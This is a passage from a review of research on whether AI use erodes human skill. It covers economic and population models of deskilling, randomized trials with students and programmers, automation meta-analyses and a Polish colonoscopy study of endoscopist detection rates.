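Suppose everyone has used AI for so long that they have lost their skills. Someone who stops using it, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, earns almost nothing at first. Their skill recovers with practice, but they keep meeting AI users who earn more, and may give up before it has recovered. Working alone spreads only if the holdout's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is above $b$. In Lambiotte's default case, this happens only when $b$ is below about 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, a population keeps whichever habit it already has. At $b=0.6$, for example, everyone would be better off as an expert earning 1, but one person who stops using AI sees only a pay cut.

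Impatience matters here as much as forgetting does. At the threshold, holdouts last an average of two time units, while skills take about five to adapt. Two units of practice raise a person's skill from zero to only 0.33. If people reconsider their use of AI once a week, as in Lambiotte's illustration, they abandon relearning after about two weeks. People who committed to a three-month course would have a much higher threshold for returning.

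Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of forgetting doesn't affect the threshold, because a holdout who has lost all skill starts from zero however long the loss took. Lambiotte concludes that training people who return to independent work should make returning easier. Tools that keep their users mentally engaged would slow forgetting, which would delay the population's tipping without changing the threshold.

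Because the two thresholds differ, a temporary advantage for AI can have permanent effects. Lambiotte tests this in a simulation where people choose at random on 2% of the occasions when they reconsider, which narrows the range of $b$ with two stable outcomes to between 0.48 and 0.82. He starts a population of 10,000 at low adoption with $b=0.6$, raises $b$ to 1.2 for a while, as a period of low prices might, and then restores it. When the advantage lasted 15 time units, the population went back to working alone in all 20 runs. At 16 units it stayed with AI in 30% of runs, and at 17 units in all of them. With weekly decisions, 16 or 17 units is about four months. The time needed for a lasting switch rises to 37 units when skills erode at a quarter of the default speed and falls to 11 when they erode at four times that speed.

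Populations with the same average skill can be heading in different directions, and a company that tracked only its average test score would miss the difference. In Lambiotte's simulations, groups that all began with 70% adoption and an average skill of 0.6 ended in opposite states, depending on who held the skill. A unit of skill in someone who still works alone had about three times the influence of a unit in an AI user, whose skill keeps eroding until they go back to working alone.

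Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, and he reports that the exact thresholds change under other rules of imitation, although the gap between them remains. His agents also never plan. An AI user who copies an expert doesn't foresee that they will earn only what their own eroded skill brings, not what the expert earns. The agents cannot coordinate either, whereas a real profession could agree to retrain everyone at once. The model therefore leaves open whether the loss would disappear if someone in charge planned ahead.

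### A manager who sees the loss coming

It need not disappear. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, give the decision to a manager who knows exactly how AI use erodes a worker's skill and who maximises total output, counting future output for less than present output. If $u$ is the intensity of AI use and $S$ the worker's skill, then

$$\text{output} = (1-u)S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)\,u$$

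$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa\,\big[\bar{S}(1-u) - S\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the part of the AI's contribution that is the same for every user, and $\beta$ is how much its contribution depends on the user's skill. Drafting reports from a template has a high $\alpha$ and a low $\beta$, while advising a client on strategy is the reverse. $\gamma$ reflects diminishing returns, since the easiest tasks go to the AI first. $\bar{S}$ is the worker's full potential, and $\kappa$ is how fast skill adjusts. The skill of a worker who uses AI half the time settles at half their full potential.

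When $\beta=1$, the best intensity of use is constant, so the case can be worked out by hand. One of Caosun and Aral's examples uses a full potential of 1, $\gamma=1$, $\kappa=0.3$ and a discount rate of 10%. With those settings and $\alpha=1$, the manager does best by using AI for 12.5% of the work. Output immediately rises from 1 to 1.11. Skill then gradually falls to 0.875, and output ends at 0.98, slightly below where it began.

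If the rates are annual, output stays above its old level for almost seven years and below it after that. At a 10% discount rate, the early gains outweigh the later losses: the present value of output is 10.16 with AI and 10 without it. A manager who foresees the later losses will therefore still adopt the system. Caosun and Aral call this outcome steady-state loss.

Steady-state loss resembles borrowing, and a worker who chose it freely would be making an informed trade. In the augmentation trap, the worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than without AI. This can happen when someone with a shorter horizon, such as a manager, makes the choice. Suppose the worker's welfare follows output, but the worker discounts the future at only 2% a year because a long career lies ahead. The same path is then worth 49.6 to the worker, against 50 without AI. With these numbers, a decision that suits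 the manager harms anyone who discounts at less than about 4.3% a year.

The other cause of the trap is that the firm does not count the value a skill has to the worker outside the current job. In both cases the worker bears the loss. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the argument to the firm, where a manager takes the savings and the organisation later lacks experienced people. In its calibrations, the wage bill improves whether or not the firm keeps a supply of trained successors, so a manager cannot detect the loss of that supply by watching the wage bill.

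Caosun and Aral also find that when the AI's contribution depends less on expertise, it adds most to the work of weaker workers, so heavy use is most beneficial where skill is lowest. Experienced workers can then reach their full potential while less experienced ones in the same job lose all their skill. The divergence that Huang and Vishnoi found among learners who only compare results can therefore occur even under a farsighted manager.

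### Practice when failures are rare

Unlike the models above, the model Singh and colleagues present in *Managing the Human Fallback* includes an AI that sometimes fails, leaving a person to do the task alone. They separate how good the AI is when it works from how often it fails, and focus on workers who are less able than the AI. These workers lose skill when the AI does the job and learn by staying involved. Singh and colleagues assume that learning requires both a working AI to learn from and failures to practise on.

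Let $h$ be the share of the work that goes through the worker, $q$ the failure rate, $f$ the learning rate and $g$ the erosion rate. Learning is proportional to $f\,h\,q(1-q)$ and erosion to $g(1-h)(1-q)$. They balance when

$$h = \frac{g}{fq+g}$$

With $f=1$ and $g=0.1$, people must work 33% of cases to hold their skill constant if the system fails in one case out of five. If it fails in one case out of a hundred, they must work 91%, so the firm can leave only 9% to the more reliable system alone.

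As future failures become rarer, a firm that needs its workers' skill only when its AI fails keeps them no more engaged than before, and often less. The quality of the AI's work when it functions doesn't affect this decision, because the firm doesn't need the workers' skill then. Such a firm also puts the most effort into its least skilled workers, because they are the cheapest to bring up to a useful standard.

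Competition for staff can reverse that priority. If workers can leave, a firm that can't compete on pay may instead offer jobs that build skill, which favours the more skilled of the workers below the AI's level. But workers take their skills with them when they leave, so if they care little about what a job will teach them, mobility leads firms to invest less in those skills.

The figure of 91% depends heavily on how people learn. Singh and colleagues also consider the case where workers learn from seeing the AI work properly, so learning no longer needs failures. The required share then becomes $g/(f+g)$, which is 9% in the example at any failure rate. Simulators also weaken the result, because they let workers practise for failures that haven't happened, as pilots do with engine failures. In the model, workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill whatever they do, so the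 formula doesn't cover experienced professionals whose skills decline without practice.

### Knowledge that people share

All these models treat skill as something an individual has. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, add the general knowledge a community shares. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. People who put effort into their own problem learn about their situation and also add a little general knowledge that others can use. For example, a programmer who tracks down a bug learns about their own code, and posting the solution on a forum helps others.

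An AI that gives people accurate advice about their own situations removes much of their reason to find things out themselves. That effort also produces general knowledge, which disappears along with it. People don't take this loss into account because the knowledge mostly benefits others. If the advice is accurate enough and effort responds strongly to it, general knowledge can dwindle to nothing, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar call knowledge collapse. Somewhat less accurate advice could then leave people better off in the long run, because they would still have a reason to find things out.

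One objection is that universities, laboratories and standards bodies produce much general knowledge on purpose, not as a by-product, and governments can pay them to produce more. An AI that made reliable discoveries and published them would also replenish the stock of knowledge. The collapse therefore depends on an assumption about where new knowledge comes from, which may fit craft knowledge and troubleshooting better than physics.

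### Relaxing the assumptions

Huang and Vishnoi's learner eventually forgets everything, which seems too pessimistic for skills that people learned thoroughly. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, let AI users sink only to a floor $\eta$. Their population resembles Lambiotte's, but AI-assisted work also loses value as more people produce similar output with similar tools. In a simplified version of the model, where people change their way of working much faster than their skills change, two stable outcomes are possible only if

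$$b_h(1-\eta) - c > 8m$$

where $b_h$ is the value of fully skilled unaided work, $c$ the penalty for similarity and $m$ the rate at which people switch for no particular reason. With their example values of $b_h=1$, $c=0.25$ and $m=0.002$, the condition fails once the floor is above about 0.73. The population then has a single resting state, and a temporary advantage for AI can't lock it in.

Regular practice could supply such a floor. If AI users did a share $r$ of their tasks alone, and learned as fast as they forgot, their skill would settle at $r$ instead of zero. Enough practice therefore removes the two-outcome result, but in this example it would take up almost three quarters of the work, before counting the output lost to practice. Less practice still narrows the range of AI benefit in which a population can get stuck. Without spontaneous switching, that range is 0.25 to 1 if the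 floor is zero, and 0.65 to 1 if the floor is 0.4. For skills that last well without practice, such as the hand-flying that Casner and colleagues tested, the floor may already be high.

The simplified version also overstates the danger when people change their habits slowly. Those who work alone then stay well ahead of the average, which gives others more reason to copy them. Lock-in weakens, but the population may split into highly skilled people and dependent ones. Frigerio and colleagues also find that improving the tools has a drawback, because more varied AI output reduces the penalty for similarity and so makes widespread adoption harder to reverse.

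A further assumption is that AI assistance teaches nothing, although many people do study the answers they get. Huang and Vishnoi test this by letting the AI's output pull the learner's skill towards the AI's own level with strength $L$. The low-skill outcome then rises from zero to

$$\frac{La}{L+D}$$

With $L=1$ and an AI of skill 0.8, that person's skill is 0.27 if $D=2$ and 0.73 if $D=0.1$. The model still has two outcomes, but few people would call someone with a skill of 0.73 dependent. The same pull lowers the skill of anyone who is better than the AI, so it could harm experts even though it helps novices.

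Huang and Vishnoi also replace the single skill with two that decay at different speeds, and both outcomes still occur in simulations. However, the learner delegates the same share of everything, whereas real users can hand over one part of a job and keep another. The model also does not cover someone who drafts with an AI and then checks and repairs the result, which is how many people use it. Such a learner gets some practice on every task, and it is unclear what value of $p$ would describe them.

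### Fitting the models to data

In a model by Park and colleagues, human ability collapses once AI capability passes a "critical threshold" of 0.85. They set the model's parameters using studies of endoscopists, pilots and users of satellite navigation. This calibration can't support the threshold, even though the number looks like something a regulator could act on.

One problem with these models is that they are fitted by adjusting one parameter to match a single data point, which can be done whether or not the model is right. In Huang and Vishnoi's resting formula, for example, if people who delegate half their tasks keep 62% of their skill, then $D$ must be 0.38/0.62, or 0.61. If they had kept 90% or 20%, a different value of $D$ would have matched just as perfectly. Testing the formula would require at least a second observation, at a different level of delegation.

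The calibration also treats a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of ability. A failure rate is the share of attempts that fell short of a standard, and measuring a loss requires comparing it with how the same people did before. If 30% would have failed even before automation, the pass rate fell from 70% to 62%, a decline of about 11%. With that figure, and again with half the tasks delegated, the resting formula gives a $D$ of 0.13 instead of 0.61. If 38% would have failed before automation, there was no loss. Any threshold based on such an estimate changes with it.

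According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), surveys that compare heavy and light users of AI at one moment link heavier use with weaker critical thinking but do not establish that anyone's skill has declined. People with weaker skills may simply use AI more, as Huang and Vishnoi's delegation equation would predict even if nobody forgot anything.

Huang and Vishnoi describe what a proper estimate would need, though they illustrate it only with invented data. Researchers would follow the same learners over many periods, record how much each one delegates, and regularly give them randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. The tasks need to be random because people who choose which ones to do alone will probably choose those they are good at. The theory would be hard to defend if early reliance made no difference to later unaided skill among people who started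 with equal ability, or if a more capable AI did not lower the level of delegation at which people tip into dependence.

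## Experiments in which the tool is taken away

Huang and Vishnoi assume that a learner gains nothing from a task that an AI does. Researchers can test assumptions like this by randomly assigning some people to practise a task with an AI tool and others to practise without it, then taking the tool away and giving everyone the same test. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so a gap in the final test reflects what happened during practice.

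The AI group usually does better while it has the tool, and a later test without it shows whether that advantage lasts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find flat or lower unaided ability afterwards, and that the result varies a lot with how people interact with the AI.

A group can score lower than another on a test without having lost any skill. Suppose both groups would have scored 60% before practice. The control group practises alone and rises to 75%, while the AI group rises to 62%. Both groups have improved, and the 13-point gap is a small case of never-skilling. Deskilling would mean a lasting fall below 60%.

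### Practice problems with a chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey, 839 of whom are in the main analysis. In autumn 2023, about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, and the students worked through practice problems and then took a closed-book exam in which each problem closely resembled one they had just practised.

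The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only in the practice period. Control classes had their textbooks and notes. Other classes had a plain chat window, much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The remaining classes had a tutor built on the same model, which was given teachers' solutions and lists of common mistakes and was instructed to give hints and never the full answer.

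| Condition | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 14 points higher | 5 points lower |
| Tutor giving hints | 36 points higher | 0.4 points lower |

The five-point loss is 17% of the control group's exam score. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 10 points, so the harm could be slight or substantial. For students who used the tutor, the interval runs from about 3 points worse to 2 points better. The tutor's hints therefore prevented most or all of the harm, but the students' large advantage during practice did not measurably improve their exam results.

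When Bastani and colleagues asked the plain GPT-4 chatbot for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Students might therefore have done badly on the exam because they had learned wrong methods from it, but there was no clear sign that they did worse on exam problems where the chatbot tended to reason wrongly about the matching practice problem.

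Copying is a better explanation. The chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although high-school students who were following the steps should have been able to catch the arithmetic errors. In the chat records, students with the plain chatbot most often just asked for the answer. Those with the tutor sent more messages and increasingly tried the problems themselves over the four sessions.

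Practice scores counted towards the students' final grades, which gave them an extra reason to copy. The trial may therefore overstate the harm in classes where practice is ungraded. On the other hand, a chatbot that was always right would have made copying more rewarding.

Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. So, like the pilots who overestimated their manual skills, they had no reason to change their habits.

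People can also learn from AI help. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics skills*, randomly assigned 274 people to receive hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help with algebra and statistics problems. Only the group given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than the group given no help, although the difference between the two hint groups was not significant.

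### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested people who already had a related skill. The study recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had programmed in Python at least weekly for over a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for writing programs that keep several operations going at once.

The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. According to *AI Analysis*, a blog commentary on the trial by Engineer's Codex, 26 of them had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, and the other 26 had only web search and documentation. The assistant could see participants' code and give them a correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, mostly on finding bugs, reading code and explaining concepts. They had known about the quiz in advance, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as quickly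 as possible.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the trial. The AI group's score was therefore 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower in relative terms, though Anthropic describes it as 17% lower. The exact gap is a little uncertain because Anthropic's own chart shows the control group at about 65%, which fits better with the gap of 4.15 points out of 27 that Engineer's Codex reports. With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

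The engineers who used AI learned less and saved little time. They finished about two minutes sooner on average than those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Engineers without AI made more mistakes, including mistakes about Trio's concepts, and had to fix them alone. Anthropic suggests this is how they got better at debugging. If that is right, AI assistance took away practice in the skill people most need to catch errors in AI-written code.

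The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
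| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or asked about concepts averaged 69%, about the same as the control group. The other 12 averaged 33%. Anthropic acknowledges that this part of the study does not establish that asking questions caused the higher scores. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, and someone who wants to understand the code will probably ask more questions and would probably also score higher without AI. The 86% figure comes from only two people.

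The SICPERS blog post *Opinionated Read* criticises the paper for not describing the coding platform well enough for others to reproduce the trial. For example, readers cannot tell whether the platform included a debugger, which could affect how much people learned from their own mistakes.

### Giving up after ten minutes of help

A person who fails to solve a problem alone may not have learned how, or may not be trying. Liu and colleagues designed three experiments to measure both. They recruited a total of 1,222 people in the United States through an online platform, and each experiment lasted about 13 to 15 minutes. The AI group worked on fractions or reading comprehension with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers gave the model each problem and its solution beforehand, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer at once.

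The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem. They knew that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay didn't depend on their score.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
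| Fractions with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the initial fraction experiment is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass by asking the AI for the answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The exclusions therefore removed the weakest people from the control group but not from the AI group.

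The researchers fixed this by testing everyone on three easy fraction problems before the AI appeared, and excluding only people who got none right or failed the attention check. The share excluded was then about 12% in both groups, and the gap shrank to 6 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 12. The 6-point gap is the better estimate for fractions. The reading experiment also had a pretest and found a gap of 13 points, but with far fewer people.

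The evidence that people gave up more often is weaker than the evidence that they solved fewer problems. In the experiment with 585 people, the difference in skipping could have been due to chance (p = 0.24). The difference was clear in the reading experiment, where the AI group skipped 8% of problems and the control group skipped almost none.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the average combines different results from different kinds of user. In the larger fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants then solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group.

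The remaining 12% said they had not used the AI, and they solved 89%. They scored 12 points higher than the control group, which had also practised without help. Practice can hardly explain that difference, so these people were probably more able or more motivated from the start, and the three questions were too few and too easy to reveal it. The same could be true of people who asked for hints. The Turkish trial is better evidence that hints protect learning, because its researchers decided who got the tutor.

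### Brain recordings of essay writers

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no tool, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Margondai and colleagues summarise the results. The more outside support people had, the less closely related the signals from different parts of their brains were. People who used the language model felt the least ownership of their essays. In the first session, 83% of them could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

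These measurements were taken while people had the tool or just after they had used it to produce a text. Someone whose essay came largely from a machine unsurprisingly thinks less during the task and remembers less of the wording, but neither finding shows that the person has become worse at writing. People who had been using the language model lost access to it only in a later session, which 18 of the 54 participants attended, too few to establish much.

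The study had also not passed peer review, and Kohrs and colleagues (2026) documented problems with its analysis and reporting in a published comment. Margondai and colleagues treat the study as "suggestive at most". It adds very little to the case that AI reduces unaided skill.

### What earlier machines did

Long before chatbots, researchers studied what happens when automation fails in simulated control rooms and cockpits. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 of these experiments. In each one, people did the same task with at least two degrees of automation. The degree is low when a system only gathers information, higher when it also interprets the information, and higher still when it chooses and carries out the action.

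Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed. They calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.51 across 16 experiments for routine performance while the automation worked, and −0.34 across nine experiments for performance after it failed completely. People therefore tended to perform better with more automation while it worked, but worse once it failed.

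The pattern was stronger in experiments that compared systems that only interpreted information with systems that also chose what to do. In those experiments, the averages were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. This suggests leaving the choice of action to people when a failure would be dangerous. However, the researchers found this boundary by searching the results for an explanation, and at most six experiments provide evidence about it, so it needs a new test.

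These failures are weak evidence of lost skill, because in all but four of the experiments the participants were students, who were mostly new to the task and had little skill to lose. Participants also tended to know less about what was happening when more of the task was automated, though this effect was weaker and less consistent. They were in a similar position to Bainbridge's operators who have to take over a process they have not been following.

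The meta-analysis also couldn't measure how much worse people did, because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. Onnasch and colleagues had to rely on which differences were statistically significant. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces at all, because the behaviour of these workplaces emerges from many interacting parts and is essentially unpredictable.

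Calculators are a closer parallel to a chatbot in a mathematics class, and the results are more encouraging. The two meta-analyses that Margondai and colleagues cite, Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), also measured how students did when they worked without the calculator. Hembree and Dessart found that average students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally became better at pencil-and-paper work, except in the fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. Ellington found the clearest gains when students could use calculators in the test, and no harm when they could not.

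A chatbot might do harm where a calculator doesn't because it takes over a different part of the work. Margondai and colleagues point out that earlier tools stored information and did sums but left the thinking to people. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to divide by what, while a student who pastes the question into a chatbot doesn't. The researchers regard this explanation as a hypothesis with limited support so far.

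A tool may be most likely to harm learning when it does the part of the task that the exercise is meant to teach. The Turkish trial fits this explanation fairly well. The plain chatbot supplied the method along with the answer, whereas the tutor left students to work out the method and did no measurable harm. The fourth-grade result may fit too, since younger pupils are still learning the arithmetic that a calculator does for them.

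### Missed practice, surprise and motivation

People in these trials may have done worse without AI because they had missed practice. But they may also have been unsettled by its sudden removal, found unaided work tedious after instant answers, or stopped caring about the result. Someone who has missed practice will still lack the skill a week later, while someone who is unsettled or bored may recover within hours.

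Surprise may have affected the results of Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the AI vanished without warning. In the two experiments with a pretest, they tried to control for this by also giving the control group a sidebar, with worked examples or test-taking tips, and removing it at the same moment. This accounts for the change in the screen, but participants would miss a list of tips less than an AI that supplies the answers. Surprise is less likely to explain the results of the other trials. The Turkish students sat an exam after every practice period, so they knew what to expect by the second session at the latest, and the programmers knew about their quiz from the start.

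Motivation is also a serious concern in Liu and colleagues' trials, because participants earned the same whether they tried or not. Skipping accounts for only part of the effect. Even if every extra problem that the AI group skipped was one they would have solved, this would explain about half of the gap in each experiment. On the problems that people did attempt, the AI group still solved fewer:

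- 71% against 83% in the initial fraction experiment
- 79% against 83% in the fraction experiment with a pretest
- about 83% against 90% in reading

People can also attempt a problem half-heartedly, so these figures do not rule out low motivation.

Among people who had mainly asked for answers, the share of problems solved fell by 11 percentage points from the pretest to the final test, while the control group's share hardly changed. People don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes, so the fall must have another cause. Perhaps the final problems were harder than the pretest, and practice helped the control group keep up. Or perhaps the people who had asked for answers no longer felt like making an effort. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but repeating it with a day's break before the final test and a bonus for correct answers would help.

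Missed practice most likely explains the results in Turkey and among the programmers. The Turkish students had their grades at stake, and their chat records show them asking for answers instead of working them out. The programmers fell furthest behind the control group on debugging, which that group had practised most. A general lack of enthusiasm would probably have lowered their scores more evenly.

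Liu and colleagues think boredom and contrast matter in their own right. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels more laborious. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they are capable of. Each handover would then make the next one more tempting. The self-reinforcing loop depends on a similar step, in which weaker performance leads people to delegate more. But the researchers never gave the AI back to see whether people who had used it would rely on it more, so this remains a prediction.

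### Skills that people already have

Most of these trials measured poor learning of new material, not the loss of established skills. The programmers were new to Trio, and the Turkish students were still consolidating what they had recently covered in class. Liu and colleagues did test adults on skills that most had learned years earlier, but only for a few minutes immediately after the AI was removed. They acknowledge that the effect might last for days or disappear within hours. They also cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework showed lasting deficits, though that trial also concerned new material.

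We can't use these trials to estimate $D$, the strength of decay relative to learning in Huang and Vishnoi's model, because nobody in them went without practice for long enough to forget anything. The trials give only indirect evidence about the model's assumption that delegated tasks teach nothing. We can tell that practising with a chatbot taught people less than practising alone, but not whether it taught them anything, because none of the three main trials included a group that skipped the practice period.

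Effects measured over an hour are also hard to extrapolate to a career. The harm could grow, since a student who copies this month's algebra will be less prepared for next month's. It could also shrink if people learn to use the tool better, as the students with the tutor seemed to do over four sessions.

A trial of skill decay would need to follow experienced workers, such as radiologists or accountants, for many months. Researchers would test everyone without AI at the start, randomly assign some of them to use it in their daily work, and repeat the test every few months, with advance notice and a reward for accuracy. At the end they would offer a short refresher course and test everyone again, because losing a skill matters much less if it returns after two days of practice than if it takes two years to rebuild. Such a trial would be expensive, and a hospital that believed its AI helped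 patients might refuse to withhold it from half its doctors. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for deskilling among people whose employers had already introduced AI, such as the endoscopists whose unaided detection rates fell after their clinics adopted it.

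## Field studies of people who work with automated systems

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Endoscopists rarely learn which adenomas they missed, so hospitals judge them by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. Some clinics now use AI that marks possible growths in the camera's picture during the examination.

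Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how often experienced endoscopists found adenomas in colonoscopies performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists no other direct evidence that clinicians get worse at working without AI after using it.

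### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

Four Polish centres were taking part in a trial of AI for bowel cancer screening. Each installed the same AI system between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the system switched on automatically for some days and off for others, so whether a patient's examination included AI depended on the date. The endoscopists therefore alternated between working with AI and without it.

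Budzyń and colleagues reviewed records from roughly three months before and three months after the system was installed. They counted only diagnostic examinations, not routine screening, and dropped the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation to give the endoscopists time to get used to the system. They also excluded patients with inflammatory bowel disease, earlier bowel surgery or a known growth, and those who were pregnant or could not safely have tissue removed. Endoscopists who had not worked in both periods were left out too. The remaining 19 had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

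| Period | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If the drop reflects worse searching, about one patient in 17 left with an adenoma that the same endoscopists would have found a few months earlier. Men and older people have more adenomas, but adjusting for age and sex made little difference. When endoscopists worked without AI, their odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced than before.

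Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists came to rely on the system and were then less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they had to decide without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the picture when AI was marking growths, and a study of breast X-rays in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. People in both studies had AI help or expected it, whereas the Polish endoscopists presumably knew when the system was off. The explanation therefore requires their less careful habits to have carried over to days when they worked without it.

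### Other reasons why detection might have fallen

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, weeks after the AI arrived, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. Because Budzyń and colleagues excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, most of their later sample probably dates from after the suspension. The records therefore can't fully separate the effects of the AI from those of the suspension.

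The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for these differences, but they did not know why 37% of all the patients had come for a colonoscopy. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) considers differences between the patient groups a major concern and expects that some remained after the adjustment. She also finds it unclear whether the trial's date rule had assigned every patient in the later group.

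Detection rates can vary greatly with the reason for a patient's visit. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, reports that doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients having check-ups after an earlier growth or cancer, but in only 30% of patients with symptoms. If the same rates applied in Poland, replacing check-up patients with symptomatic patients would lower detection by 2.7 percentage points for every tenth of all patients replaced, and about 22% would have to be replaced to produce the whole fall. But the recorded share of check-up patients rose from 15% to 17%. Unless the mix of patients with no recorded reason changed dramatically, a change in the reasons for visits probably explains at most part of the fall.

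The endoscopists may also have been working faster. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors tired or short of time. Endoscopists do most of their searching while withdrawing the camera, and those who withdraw it faster may miss more. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times, which Zhou considers an important omission.

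The increase in the endoscopists' workload is hard to judge. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations. These numbers are surprisingly similar for four separate clinics, and Budzyń and colleagues do not explain why. If each centre supplied about 200 records rather than all its eligible examinations, the apparent doubling would exaggerate the change in workload.

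The detection rate on days with AI doesn't show whether the endoscopists had lost skill. It was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had the system. They may have become worse at searching, with the AI making up about half of the loss. But the same three percentages could also have resulted if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists were hurrying, and the AI found a few extra growths.

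The average number of adenomas per examination, one of the study's secondary measures, fell from 0.54 to 0.43 (p = 0.07). This relative decline of 20% is almost the same as the 21% decline in the detection rate. Critics have also noted that the secondary measures did not fall significantly, but this one narrowly missed significance because a few patients with many adenomas make the average noisy. It therefore supports the main result more than it undermines it.

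The number of advanced adenomas detected, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed at 0.06 per examination. This could mean that the endoscopists missed only less dangerous growths, but there were so few advanced adenomas that the data are also compatible with a 20% decline. Neither version of the detection rate included sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas. The gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov raised this in a letter to the journal, and Budzyń and colleagues agreed that the loss could be greater for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort.

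Even if using AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any ability. Osmani doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, describe a similar possibility that they call skill reallocation. Endoscopists who trust a system to spot growths may focus on exposing the whole bowel wall or on deciding which growths matter. Someone who has stopped searching carefully could start again as soon as they were told to, but someone who has lost the skill would need retraining. The difference matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because patients would be harmed equally in the meantime.

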